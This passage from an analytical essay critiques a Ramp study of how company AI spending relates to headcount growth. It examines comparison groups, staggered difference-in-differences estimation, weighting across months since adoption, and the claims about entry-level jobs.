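| Average headcount | 103.9 | 144.2 | 193.4 | 26.7 |
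| Median headcount | 26.8 | 46.8 | – | – |
| Median headcount growth over the previous year | 1.6% | 6.0% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Average salary | $93,847 | $110,346 | $103,916 | $125,683 |
| Firms in technology-adjacent sectors | 25.9% | 54.2% | 50.2% | 63.8% |
| Engineers as a share of staff | 18.6% | 26.8% | – | – |
| Firms with venture capital backing | 9.5% | 34.0% | – | – |
| Firms with private equity backing | 6.0% | 9.4% | – | – |

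The technology-adjacent sectors are information (which includes software, internet and media companies), finance and insurance, and professional, scientific and technical services. Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies they expect to grow fast. A dash in the table means the paper gives that figure only for adopters as a whole.

For a study of employment, the difference in earlier growth matters most. The median high-intensity adopter grew 8.9% in the year before it adopted AI, while the median never-adopter grew 1.6%. Some of this gap may come from timing, because the figure for a firm that adopted in early 2023 covers growth during 2022, when US employers were hiring faster than in 2024. But even over the same calendar months, adopters' headcount was already climbing before adoption, while never-adopters' headcount was comparatively flat.

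The high-intensity adopters, the only group with a measurable gain (10.2%), have on average only about a quarter as many people as never-adopters. The paper's abstract can give the opposite impression because it describes adopters as "already larger, more technical, faster-growing firms". So can Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, which lists similar traits before adding that "These firms then grow faster upon adoption." Adopters as a whole are larger than never-adopters, but only because the low-intensity adopters are large and outnumber the high-intensity ones by more than two to one. A few very big companies raise the average for never-adopters, whose median size is 26.8 people. Since average company size usually exceeds the median, the typical high-intensity adopter is probably somewhat smaller than the typical never-adopter.

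### Where adoption is most common

By December 2025, AI adoption in the sample was highest among information firms (53.7%), followed by firms in finance and insurance (43.6%) and professional and technical services (36.0%). The rate was 22.8% in manufacturing, 21.7% in retail, 15.1% in construction and 14.3% in health care. It was lowest in accommodation and food (11.5%) and arts and entertainment (11.3%).

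Adoption also rises with firm size, from 14.3% of firms with fewer than 10 workers to 38.6% of those with 100 to 249. It then levels off, at 41.5% for firms with 250 to 999 workers and 40.0% for larger ones. Among adopters, small firms spend more per worker.

Among firms with no engineers, 11.8% had adopted AI. The rate was highest, at 38.5%, among firms where engineers made up 30% to 50% of the staff, and fell to 32.9% where they made up more than half. Kharazian and colleagues guess that mixed workforces have enough technical people to set up the tools and enough other work to try them on.

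These numbers come from the paper's charts. Its text gives slightly different ones: 12% for the smallest firms, 41–43% for those above 250 workers, 9% for firms without engineers and 36% at the peak. The text may describe an earlier version of the data. In October 2026 the website of Ramp Economics Lab, the company's research group, still listed the paper as last updated in June. The two sets of numbers differ by only two or three percentage points and show the same pattern.

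Ramp also reported that who funds a company predicts AI adoption better than the company's sector does. The published percentages imply that about 56% of venture-backed firms in the sample adopted AI, compared with 21% of other firms, a gap of 35 points. For technology-adjacent firms the rates are about 43% and 18%, a gap of 25 points. These gaps fit the claim, but "technology-adjacent" is a broad category, and the information sector alone has nearly the same adoption rate as venture-backed firms. Many venture-backed firms are also software companies, so separating the two influences would take a model that includes both.

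Investors usually fund young companies to help them expand, so a venture-backed firm might buy AI and hire ten people in the same year without one causing the other.

### Comparing growth instead of size

Because adopters and other firms differ so much, we would learn little from comparing their sizes after adoption. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed. In *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) call it "arguably the most popular quasi-experimental research design". Quasi-experimental designs are for settings where nobody assigned the treatment at random.

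Suppose that over one year a group of AI adopters grows from an average of 20 people to 22, while a comparison group grows from 100 to 104. The adopters grew 10% and the comparison firms 4%. If the adopters would also have grown 4% without AI, they would have ended the year with 20.8 people. They have 22, which is 5.8% more. In logarithms, the calculation is a subtraction:

ln(22/20) − ln(104/100) = 0.095 − 0.039 = 0.056 log points, or 5.8%

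Kharazian and colleagues use logarithms, which means they assume that without AI adoption the two groups would have grown by the same percentage, not by the same number of people. If growth were counted in people, the same data would give an estimate of minus two, because the adopters added two and the comparison firms added four.

The assumption that both groups would have changed alike without AI is called parallel trends. In the example, the comparison firms' 4% stands in for how much the adopters would have grown without adopting AI, which nobody can observe. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, call the assumption "fundamentally untestable" for this reason. Researchers can only check whether the two groups moved together before adoption. If they did, the assumption is more plausible.

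### Pre-period flags

Kharazian and colleagues run this check for each of the 11 months from the twelfth to the second before adoption, comparing each with the last month before adoption (month −1). For month −6, for example, they check whether headcount changed by the same percentage in both groups between month −6 and month −1. They flag a month if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

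A steady difference in growth is easy to recognise in these estimates. Suppose AI has no effect, but adopters always grow 0.5 log points a month faster than the comparison firms. The estimates would be −5.5 for month −12, −2.5 for month −6, zero by definition for month −1, +3.5 for month 6 and +6.5 for month 12. These points form a straight line through the adoption date. A real effect that began at adoption would appear as a bend or a jump in the line.

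This works only if the same baseline applies before and after adoption. By default, some widely used software compares each month before adoption with the month just before it, but compares later months with month −1. *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (Roth, 2024) tested these default settings on simulated data with a steady difference in trends and no treatment effect. The graph was fairly flat before treatment and sloped upwards afterwards, as if the treatment had worked. Kharazian and colleagues use the single baseline that Roth recommends, so their graphs avoid this problem.

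Counting flags is still a crude way to judge the result. If two groups grew alike, each month would have a 5% chance of a flag, and 11 independent months would produce at least one flag 43% of the time. The months are not independent, because each is compared with month −1. If adopters' headcount were unusually low that month, every earlier month would look too high, and several flags could appear together. *Base periods*, a software guide to this kind of analysis, advises researchers to read "the full pattern and its uncertainty rather than counting significant coefficients". Having no flags does not prove that trends were parallel either, since a noisy estimate can hide a real difference.

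### Why never-adopters are a poor comparison

The check fails badly when never-adopters are the comparison group. For total headcount, it flags all 11 months for low-intensity adopters and 8 of 11 for high-intensity adopters. Chance could produce a few flags, but this many fit the growth figures, which show that adopters were expanding faster long before they bought AI.

The growth rates in the table suggest how much this could distort the result. If high-intensity adopters kept growing 8.9% a year and never-adopters 1.6%, the adopters would be nearly 8% ahead on average over the 24 months after adoption, even if AI had no effect. This estimate is rough because it uses medians and fast growth often slows. The comparison group also matters for low-intensity adopters, whose headcount appears to rise 6.5% relative to never-adopters but shows no detectable change relative to later adopters.

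The never-adopters pass the check for one important outcome, entry-level headcount at high-intensity adopters. The comparison with never-adopters has no flagged months, and the authors' preferred comparison, with later adopters, has two. Most other outcomes, including engineering and management jobs, have many flagged months.

Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) faced the same problem in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, where they found that Danish adopters were larger than non-adopters and employed more people in occupations exposed to AI. They addressed it differently, by comparing each firm's employment with the path it was already on and testing whether adopters departed from their paths more than non-adopters did. This method accounts for earlier growth directly, but it relies on the earlier path being a good forecast.

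Kharazian and colleagues compare adopters with firms that adopted AI later rather than with firms that never did. A software start-up that bought AI in January 2024 probably has more in common with one that bought it in March 2025 than with a restaurant that never bought it. The researchers also compare high-intensity adopters only with firms that later became high-intensity adopters, and low-intensity adopters only with firms that later became low-intensity adopters.

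The preferred estimates do not use the 15,926 never-adopters. The full sample has 21,559 firms, but the headline result comes from 1,664 high-intensity adopters that serve as each other's comparison group at different times. The term "not yet treated" can obscure the exclusion of never-adopters, because *Getting Started with the did Package*, a guide to software for the method, includes them in that group.

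The check gives better results with this comparison. For total headcount, it flags no months for the low-intensity group and three for the high-intensity group. Part of the improvement for high-intensity adopters may come from lower precision. With fewer comparison firms, the standard error of the headcount estimate rises from 0.015 to 0.022, and wider intervals produce fewer flags.

The paper also includes a chart of average headcount, in which adopters and later adopters follow nearly the same path before adoption. The chart combines both intensity groups, and large firms dominate the average. It therefore shows little about high-intensity adopters, which are 30% of all adopters but employ only about 5% of adopters' staff.

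### A possible bias in the comparison group

Comparing firms within intensity groups could introduce its own bias. The study sorts firms into these groups partly by headcount. An early adopter's headcount comes from before the period in which the study measures its growth, but a later adopter's comes from after the months in which it served as a comparison.

Suppose two firms each have 20 employees in January 2024 and start spending $600 a month on AI in January 2025. By then, one still has 20 employees and spends $30 per employee, while the other has grown to 40 and spends $15. If the cut-off for high intensity were $20 per employee, only the firm that did not grow would be in the high-intensity comparison group for 2024. That group would then grow too slowly to be a fair comparison, and the early adopters' gains would look too large. The opposite would happen in the low-intensity group.

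This problem doesn't arise if AI spending rises in proportion to staff, because the second firm would then spend $1,200 and be in the same group as the first. Kharazian and colleagues could test for this bias by sorting every firm using its headcount at one early date.

### Why staggered adoption needs a special method

Firms in the study began paying for AI at different times from late 2022 onwards. Economists call this staggered adoption. For many years they usually handled it with a two-way fixed effects regression:

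Y(i,t) = η(i) + θ(t) + α × D(i,t) + error

Y(i,t) is the log headcount of firm i in month t. The term η(i) accounts for lasting differences between firms, and θ(t) for whatever affects all firms in a given month. D(i,t) is 1 once the firm has adopted AI and 0 before. The coefficient α is supposed to be the effect of adoption.

The regression works well if the effect is the same for every firm and never changes. If it grows over time, α can be badly wrong. Suppose two firms would both have stayed the same size without AI. Firm A adopts in period 2 and firm B in period 3, and adoption raises their headcounts by these amounts, in hundredths of a log point:

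| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Firm B | 0 | 0 | 5 |

AI has increased headcount in every period after adoption, yet the regression gives α = 0 because it averages two comparisons. Between periods 1 and 2, A gains 5 while B, which has not adopted, gains nothing, so the estimate is +5. Between periods 2 and 3, B gains 5 while A gains 10, so the estimate is −5. The second comparison treats A as a firm without AI, although A is still growing because of the AI it adopted earlier. If A had reached 20 in period 3, α would have been negative.

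*Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) calls this a "forbidden comparison". The comparison would be a serious problem in a study of AI and jobs, because a firm may take months to start using the tools and then hire.

### The Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator

Kharazian and colleagues avoid forbidden comparisons by using a method developed by Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna. It splits the problem into many small difference-in-differences estimates and then averages them. Each one measures the effect on the firms that adopted in month g, as seen in a later month t. For intensity group k, the effect is

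ATTₖ(g,t) = E[ Yₜ(g) − Yₜ(0) | G = g, group k ]

ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated", and E means the average. Yₜ(g) is a firm's log headcount in month t given that it adopted in month g, and Yₜ(0) is what its log headcount would have been if it had still not adopted. Yₜ(0) is unobservable for these firms, so the method fills it in with the growth of firms that adopted after month t. Leaving sector aside, and using only firms in group k, the estimate is

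average of (Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎) for firms with G = g, minus average of (Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎) for firms with G > t

For high-intensity firms that adopted AI in January 2024, the baseline is December 2023. The estimated effect in July 2024 is their growth since the baseline minus the growth of high-intensity firms that adopted in August 2024 or later. For December 2024, the method subtracts the growth of those that adopted in 2025. Firms leave the comparison group when they adopt, so it never includes firms already using AI.

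The comparison group therefore shrinks over time. Firms had to adopt by December 2025 to be sorted by intensity, so November 2025 is the last month with any firms that had not yet adopted. An estimate for 24 months after adoption can come only from firms that adopted by November 2023. At 24 months, firms that adopted in November 2023 can be compared only with those that adopted in December 2025.

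The method also requires that adoption had no effect before its recorded date. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2025) call this the "no-anticipation assumption" in *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods*. A firm would violate it by hiring in preparation for an AI project, or if its staff used free chatbots for a year before the first invoice.

### Sector adjustment and averaging

The preferred estimates adjust for sector, because firms in some sectors adopt AI earlier and grow faster. Suppose 60% of the adopters are information firms and 40% are builders, while the comparison group is 30% information firms and 70% builders. Suppose also that information firms in the comparison group grow 8% and builders 2%, for an average of 3.8%. If the comparison group had the adopters' mix of sectors, its average would be 5.6%. If adopters grew 10%, the adjustment would reduce their lead from 6.2 points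 to 4.4.

The study makes this adjustment with a "doubly robust" version of the estimator. One model predicts growth from a firm's sector, and another gives more weight to comparison firms in sectors where adopters are common. The estimate is valid if either model is right.

The authors do not adjust for anything else, including size, venture backing or earlier growth. They write that adding growth and other firm-level controls in earlier versions did little to improve the pre-period checks. Publishing those versions would still have been useful, since a recent funding round could affect both AI spending and hiring after adoption without any visible change in the months before.

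Finally, the study averages the monthly estimates that are the same number of months from adoption, which shows how the effect develops over time. For the single figures in its main tables, including the 10.2%, it averages the estimates across all groups of adopters and all months from adoption to month 24, giving larger groups more weight.

This simple average gives more weight to early adopters because they have more months of data. If one group of firms has 20 months of estimates and another group of the same size has 5, the first gets 80% of the weight. *Getting Started with the did Package* warns about this and recommends averaging within each group of adopters first, then across groups. In its simulated example, the simple average is 1.66 and the recommended one is 1.49. The difference could be larger or smaller in the Ramp and Revelio data, where the extra weight goes to firms that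 bought AI in 2023, when the tools were much weaker than at the end of the study.

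## How much headcount grew, when, and at what level of spending

Kharazian and colleagues compared the change in adopters' headcount with that of later adopters in the same intensity group, their preferred comparison, and with that of firms that never adopted AI. Each figure in the table is the average difference over the first 24 months after adoption, adjusted for sector.

| Adopters | Compared with | Coefficient (standard error) | Change in headcount | 95% confidence interval | Pre-period flags |
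|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-intensity | Later high-intensity adopters | 0.097 (0.022) | +10.2% | +5.5% to +15.0% | 3 of 11 |
| Low-intensity | Later low-intensity adopters | −0.006 (0.016) | −0.6% | −3.7% to +2.6% | 0 of 11 |
| High-intensity | Never-adopters | 0.118 (0.015) | +12.6% | +9.3% to +15.9% | 8 of 11 |
| Low-intensity | Never-adopters | 0.063 (0.011) | +6.5% | +4.2% to +8.8% | 11 of 11 |

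The estimates that compare adopters with never-adopters are larger, and they have smaller standard errors because there are nearly 16,000 never-adopters. They still deserve less weight, because adopters were already growing faster than never-adopters before buying AI. The study includes them only "for completeness".

Subtracting one set of estimates from the other shows roughly how much faster later adopters grew than never-adopters before they bought AI. The difference is about 0.069 log points for later light spenders but only about 0.021 for later heavy spenders. One would expect the opposite order, because in the year before adoption the median heavy spender grew 8.9% and the median light spender 5.4%. The subtraction is crude, since the two comparisons cover somewhat different months and the growth figures are medians. Still, the 10.2% estimate depends on later heavy spenders being a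 fair guide to how the earlier ones would have grown without AI. If the later ones were unusually slow growers, the estimate is too high.

### The gain month by month

The authors also estimated the gap separately for each month since adoption. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022), a review of recent work on the method, explains that each such estimate is a weighted average across firms that adopted at different dates.

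For high-intensity adopters the path looks like this:

| Months since adoption | Coefficient | Gap in headcount | Staff at a firm that would otherwise have 27 | Latest adoption date that can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 27.1 | November 2025 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 2.0% | 27.5 | August 2025 |
| 6 | 0.071 | 7.4% | 29.0 | May 2025 |
| 12 | 0.188 | 20.7% | 32.6 | November 2024 |
| 18 | 0.277 | 31.9% | 35.6 | May 2024 |
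| 24 | 0.452 | 57.1% | 42.4 | November 2023 |

There is no comparison group after November 2025, which determines the dates in the last column. A firm that adopted in May 2025 reached its sixth month that November, so it is not included in the later rows.

The headcount gap between heavy spenders and the comparison firms barely changed in the first three months. From month 3 to month 18 it widened at a fairly steady rate of about 0.017 log points a month, so heavy spenders grew roughly 1.7% a month faster. Kharazian and colleagues say that the gains "compounded over time", but over this period they did so only in the sense that any steady percentage growth compounds. The monthly rate rose to 0.029 only after month 18, where the fewest firms remain and, as the researchers warn, the confidence intervals are wider.

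The estimated 57% difference in headcount at month 24 probably has causes besides AI, because firms spent little on AI compared with the salaries of the extra employees. By that estimate, a firm that would otherwise have had 27 people has 42, and at the group's average salary the 15 extra people cost about $1.9 million a year. At the average rate for the first three months, the same firm's AI bill would be about $11,000 a year. Spending rose after those months, though Kharazian says it did not reach thousands of dollars per employee. A cheap tool can in principle open up a profitable line of business, so low spending doesn't rule out a large effect.

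### Why the average is 10.2% when the path reaches 57%

The paper's results section says that high-intensity firms "grew headcount 10.2 percent in the two years after adoption", and the announcement uses nearly the same words. This estimate is the average gap between adopters and comparison firms over the whole period, including the early months when there was hardly any gap. Most readers would instead take it to mean that a firm with 100 people at adoption had 110 two years later. If we draw straight lines between the published points, the gap passes 10.2% between months 7 and 8.

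Even so, 10.2% looks low. If every month from 0 to 24 counted equally, the same straight lines would give an average of about 0.19 log points, or 21%. The study's average is lower because it weights each month by the number of firms it can observe in that month, and many firms adopted too recently to have any late months.

The paper does not include the number of firms that contribute to each month, so the counts below are invented. They start at 100 firms and fall steadily.

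| Months since adoption | Coefficient | Firms observed (invented) | Coefficient × firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 100 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.071 | 75 | 5.3 |
| 12 | 0.188 | 50 | 9.4 |
| 18 | 0.277 | 25 | 6.9 |
| 24 | 0.452 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Total | | 255 | 24.2 |

Dividing 24.2 by 255 gives 0.095, very close to the reported 0.097. An unweighted average of the five coefficients would be 0.198. The largest coefficient has little effect on the reported figure because it is based on only five firms.

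The real counts probably fall in a similar way. High-intensity adopters average 13.4 months of data after adoption, but the last three calendar months have no comparison firms, so the average firm has about ten usable months.

The same thing happens in the simulated data of *Getting Started with the did Package*, where the true effect is 1 in the first period after treatment, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. Weighting by the number of observations gives 1.66, while giving each length of exposure the same weight gives 1.99. Both calculations are correct, but the first describes the average observation in the data and the second describes the average over a full three periods of exposure.

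So 10.2% is a poor estimate of how much larger a heavy spender will be after two years, and it is far too low if the monthly path is right. But 57% can't safely replace it, because it comes only from firms that adopted by November 2023 and compares them only with firms that adopted more than two years after they did.

### Does the path show a learning curve?

The authors interpret the slow start as a learning curve. In their view, a company needs time to find uses for AI, settle on good practices and build the tools into its routines before it grows enough to hire. Kharazian wrote that firms "don’t increase their headcount until 6-12 months following adoption".

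The estimates suggest that the gap began growing before month 6. It grew from 2.0% to 7.4% between months 3 and 6, about as fast as it grew over the following year. Month 6 may be roughly when the gap becomes large enough to distinguish from chance, but the exact month is hard to determine because the paper plots confidence intervals for the monthly estimates without printing standard errors.

Hiring and data collection could account for a delay of about three months, even if companies needed no time to learn to use AI. A company that decides to hire on the day it buys AI still has to advertise the job, interview people and wait for someone to start. The hire appears in Revelio's data only after the new employee updates a profile and Revelio collects it.

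The headcount gap between heavy spenders and the comparison firms widened by 0.017 log points in the first three months and by 0.051 in the next three. This acceleration is one point in favour of the authors' reading, because the gap would have widened at a steady rate from the first month if heavy spenders had been growing faster by a constant amount. Something seems to have changed at about the time of adoption or soon after, although a new funding round could produce the same pattern.

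The rest of the curve has a different problem because the firms in the average change from month to month. Firms that adopted in 2025 appear only in the early part, so the end of the curve comes entirely from firms that adopted in 2023. If the 2023 adopters had larger gains from the beginning, the average would rise as the other firms dropped out.

Suppose 100 early adopters are 30% larger than their comparison firms in their first year and 25% larger in their second. Another 100 firms adopt later and are 5% larger in their first year, but the data end before their second. The early adopters' gap shrinks, yet the average gap rises from 17.5% in year one to 25% in year two because the second average leaves out the later adopters. The rise therefore doesn't show that firms gain more with experience.

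Callaway and Sant'Anna warned about this when they introduced the estimator that the study uses. They constructed an example in which the effect shrinks over time for every group of adopters while the combined path rises. They recommend following a fixed set of firms. To study the first 12 months, for example, a researcher would include only firms observed for at least 12 months after adoption. Studying a longer period this way leaves fewer firms in the sample.

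Kharazian and colleagues do not report a path for a fixed set of firms. A path for the heavy spenders that adopted by November 2024 would cover the first year, when the published gap rises from 0.3% to 20.7%. The learning-curve explanation would be much more convincing if that group showed the same rise. The published path fits a learning curve, but it would also fit a group of early adopters that were growing unusually fast.

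### Does the difference between the groups show a threshold?

Because only the heavy spenders grew, Kharazian wrote that adoption is "subject to a minimum threshold". He put spending in the top third at about $30 per employee a month and presented this as good news because the sum is small. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*, a news report from the day of publication, listed the small sum among the study's caveats.

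The two groups' coefficients differ by 0.103. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.027, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large.

The difference between heavy and light spenders could reflect a threshold below which spending has no effect on headcount and above which it leads to growth. But the results are just as compatible with a gradual relationship in which light spenders gained too little for the study to detect. Light spenders paid $2.78 per employee a month, about 8% of the heavy spenders' $33.67. If the gain were proportional to spending, light spenders would be expected to gain 8% of the heavy spenders' 0.097 log points, or 0.008. That is well within the confidence interval for light spenders, which runs from −0.037 to +0.025.

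The published figures don't show where the spending threshold is, if there is one. The $33.67 is only an average for the heavy spenders, and the paper doesn't give the cut-off between the groups. It also merges the bottom and middle thirds of adopters into one low-intensity group, so readers can't see whether headcount grew in the middle third alone. No gain there would support a threshold, while a gain of 3% or 4% would suggest that the effect builds up gradually.

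The paper concludes that company-wide chat subscriptions "do not appear to be enough to drive gains", but its results don't test this, because it gives no headcount estimates by type of product. Light spenders averaged $2.78 per employee, which at $20 to $30 per subscription pays for one subscription for every seven to eleven people. A company that bought one for everyone would spend about ten times as much, and might well count as high-intensity.

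Firm size also complicates the comparison. Heavy spenders had 27 employees on average before adoption and light spenders had 193, so hiring three people would increase headcount by 11% at the average heavy spender and by 1.6% at the average light spender. AI may also help small companies expand more than large ones, as Kharazian's explanation about fixed costs would suggest. In that case, the light spenders might have grown little because they were large, and spending more would not have changed that. The paper has no estimates for light and heavy spenders of similar size, which would help separate the effect of spending from that of size.

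Heavy spenders' lead over light spenders also shrinks when both groups are measured against the same never-adopters, to 0.055 log points (0.118 − 0.063), about half the difference in the preferred estimates. Before adoption, the median heavy spender was growing 3.5 percentage points a year faster than the median light spender, which could account for some of the remaining difference. Kharazian and colleagues argue that the pattern across the groups "strengthens our interpretation", because the firms that used AI most also grew most. It does so a little, but the groups also differed in size, sector and earlier growth, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it would be if they differed only in spending.

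Kharazian combined the two readings to advise business owners who had tried AI and seen no gains to "keep at it". The study offers no evidence that persistence helps light spenders. They had an average of 14.7 months of data after adoption, slightly more than the heavy spenders, and still showed no detectable growth. The study also doesn't show what happens when a light spender raises its budget, because it groups firms by their first three months of spending. A firm that starts small and later spends heavily stays in the low-intensity group.

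### All adopters together, and what the percentages mean in jobs

The statement that firms adopting AI grew by 10.2% seems to describe adopters in general. The paper's preferred design contains no estimate for all adopters together, but averaging the two groups by their number of firms gives a rough one:

(1,664 × 0.097 + 3,969 × (−0.006)) / 5,633 = 0.024

On average, adopting firms' headcount grew by an estimated 2.5% more than that of their comparison firms, a quarter of the headline figure. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 5%, so the difference is just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

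The study gives every firm in a group the same weight, whatever its size, so the average can also differ greatly from the change in total jobs. Suppose one firm grows from 10 people to 15 and another shrinks from 1,000 to 950. The average change in log headcount is 0.177, which converts to a gain of 19%, even though total employment has fallen from 1,010 to 965.

The figures below are only a rough illustration of how many workers the percentages could represent. Each figure is a group's total staff before adoption multiplied by its estimated percentage change, as if large and small firms had changed at the same rate. The ranges extend two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

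| | High-intensity adopters | Low-intensity adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Staff before adoption | 44,000 | 768,000 |
| Estimated change in headcount | +10.2% | −0.6% |
| Equivalent in jobs | +4,500 | −4,600 |
| Range in jobs | +2,400 to +6,700 | −29,000 to +20,000 |

Across heavy and light spenders combined, the total change could be anything from about 25,000 jobs lost to 25,000 gained, relative to the comparison firms. Light spenders employ about 17 times as many people as heavy spenders, so even a tiny percentage change there outweighs the whole gain at heavy spenders. The estimated gain at heavy spenders and loss at light spenders almost exactly cancel out, but this is a coincidence, because the −0.6% change at light spenders is well within the range of chance.

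Kharazian and colleagues conclude that their preferred results "show no evidence that AI adoption is producing layoffs". That accurately describes the estimates, but they are also consistent with a loss at light spenders more than six times as large as the gain at heavy spenders. We therefore can't tell from the paper whether adopters as a whole added or lost jobs. The researchers could address this more directly by weighting each firm by its headcount, which they already have for every firm in the sample.

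## Entry-level jobs, other roles and sectors

Kharazian and colleagues also split each firm's headcount by seniority. At high-intensity adopters, entry-level headcount rose 12.0% (0.113 log points, standard error 0.030) relative to later high-intensity adopters, while non-entry headcount rose 7.7%. They also estimated the change in each seniority level's share of a firm's staff, in percentage points.

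| | High-intensity: headcount | 95% confidence interval | High-intensity: share of staff | Low-intensity: headcount | Low-intensity: share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level | +12.0% | +5.6% to +18.7% | +1.15 | −1.7% | −0.52 |
| Non-entry | +7.7% | +2.9% to +12.6% | −1.14 | +0.4% | +0.52 |
| Manager-plus (part of non-entry) | +6.7% | +2.6% to +11.0% | −1.52 | +1.0% | +0.66 |

High-intensity adopters had more managers after adoption, but the rest of the staff grew faster, so the managers' share fell. The entry-level gain drew attention because the Stanford payroll study had found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs, as Gaines (2026) reported in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job*.

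At light spenders, by contrast, the entry-level share of staff fell and the mix shifted towards managers. In the announcement, Kharazian described the rise at heavy spenders but left out this fall. It is small, about one person at a firm of 193, and the number of entry-level workers at light spenders did not detectably change. But light spenders had about 397,000 entry-level workers before adoption, compared with about 16,500 at heavy spenders, so they matter more for anyone looking for a first job.

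### Did entry-level jobs grow faster than the rest?

The announcement says that entry-level headcount "grew even faster" than total headcount. The two estimates, 12.0% for entry-level and 10.2% for total headcount, are too close to support this on their own. They differ by 0.016 log points, less than the standard error of either. The paper doesn't give the standard error of the difference. The estimates tend to move together because entry-level workers are part of the total, but even if their correlation were 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.014, nearly as large as the difference.

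The share estimates are a better test because they compare junior and senior staff within the same firm. The 1.15-point rise in the entry-level share has a standard error of 0.58 and a confidence interval from 0.01 to 2.28, so it is barely significant at the 5% level. The non-entry share should fall by exactly the same amount, yet the estimate for that share is significant only at the 10% level. The evidence for a fall in the manager-plus share is stronger, with an estimate about two and a half standard errors from zero.

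Kharazian and colleagues write that entry-level workers make up a higher share of staff at the end of the 24 months, but the 1.15-point figure is an average over the whole period, like the 10.2%.

The entry-level lead nearly disappears when the comparison group is never-adopters, with entry-level headcount rising 11.5% and non-entry headcount 10.8%. But this comparison probably overstates the non-entry increase, because 9 of the 11 months before adoption are flagged for non-entry headcount and none are for entry-level headcount.

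### Adding one before taking the logarithm

Some firms have no customer-service staff or no entry-level staff in a given month, and zero has no logarithm. For every outcome except total headcount and the shares, Kharazian and colleagues therefore add one to the count y and use log(1 + y). They write that readers can treat the results as approximate percentages. The approximation is good for large groups of workers and poor for small ones, as it shows if every group really grows by 10%:

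| Workers before | Workers after | Change in log(1 + y) | Growth it appears to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 0.094 | 9.9% |
| 10 | 11 | 0.087 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.049 | 5.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.023 | 2.3% |

The fractions are realistic because Revelio's weights produce counts that are not whole numbers.

The average high-intensity adopter had 9.9 entry-level workers, and the distortion is modest at that size. A coefficient of 0.113 means growth of about 13% rather than 12%, or 1.3 more entry-level workers. The non-entry coefficient means about 1.4 more workers on top of 16.8. The total is 2.7 extra workers, or 10% of the average firm's 26.7, which agrees with the headline estimate. About half of the additional jobs were above entry level.

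Growth from zero to one is harder to interpret. The first hire adds 0.69 to log(1 + y), as much as doubling headcount does at a large firm, but growth from zero can't be expressed as a percentage. The 0.69 also depends on the unit. If y were measured in months of work per year instead of people, the same hire would raise y from 0 to 12 and add 2.56, while growth from 10 people to 11 would still add about 0.09.

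Chen and Roth (2022) proved in *Logs with zeros* that when a treatment changes how many units are at zero, rescaling the outcome can make such an estimate any size. They replicated papers from a leading economics journal that used a similar transformation. In half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimate by more than its original size. One remedy they suggest is Poisson regression, which can express the change in the average count as a percentage of what the average would otherwise have been. Kharazian and colleagues don't say how many firms had no entry-level staff, but there are probably some, since the sample includes firms of five people.

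### Headcount and hiring

"Entry-level hiring grew 12% in the high-intensity group," Kharazian wrote in the announcement, and Dunham repeated the claim in similar words. The study measured how many entry-level workers a firm had, which depends on departures as well as hiring. Revelio Labs calculates each month's count by adding arrivals to the previous count and subtracting departures.

Entry-level headcount can rise 12% because hiring rose by a much larger percentage, or without any rise in hiring. Suppose a firm has 10 entry-level workers, hires four a year, and loses four a year to resignations and promotions. It could reach 11.2 workers a year later by hiring 5.2, which is 30% more than before, or by hiring four as usual and losing only 2.8.

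Slower promotion would also fit the share results. If AI let each manager supervise more people, juniors might wait longer to become managers, which would raise the entry-level share and lower the manager-plus share without any extra hiring. Revelio's data include arrivals and departures, and the paper lists hiring and attrition among the outcomes the data can measure, but it reports no estimates for either.

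### Do these firms want young people who know AI?

Kharazian believes that employers who use AI heavily are choosing a different kind of candidate, "people who know how to use AI and use it well", and that the natural place to look for them is among recent graduates. He told Dunham that students and recent graduates "are already quite AI native". He cites conversations the team had with hiring managers while preparing the paper, but doesn't say how many managers they spoke to or how they chose them. The conversations therefore show that some employers think this way, but not how many.

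The study has no data on whether new hires knew how to use AI. It doesn't report their ages or graduation years, and the broad entry-level band is a poor substitute for them. The researchers could test Kharazian's idea more directly, because Revelio records the skills people list and searches profiles and job postings for mentions of AI tools. If Kharazian is right, new staff at firms that spend heavily on AI should list AI skills more often than new staff at similar firms that haven't yet adopted it.

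The results by role give his argument little support. Entry-level engineers might seem the obvious AI-fluent recruits, but their share of staff at heavy spenders barely changed (+0.015 points, with a standard error of 0.386). The increase in the entry-level share seems to have come from outside engineering. The shares of customer service, administration and sales all rose, though none of these changes is significant at the 5% level.

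A simpler explanation is that small companies hire juniors as they grow. A firm of 27 already has a chief executive and probably a head of finance, so its next three hires will probably be more junior. The sample's averages fit this. Entry-level workers make up 50.4% of staff at the average never-adopter, but 63% of all never-adopters' staff combined. For adopters, the figures are 42.1% and 51%. The combined figures can be higher only if larger firms tend to have larger entry-level shares. A few big employers of junior staff could produce these gaps, so they are only suggestive. A good test would be whether the entry-level share rose more at heavy spenders than at firms that grew equally fast without AI.

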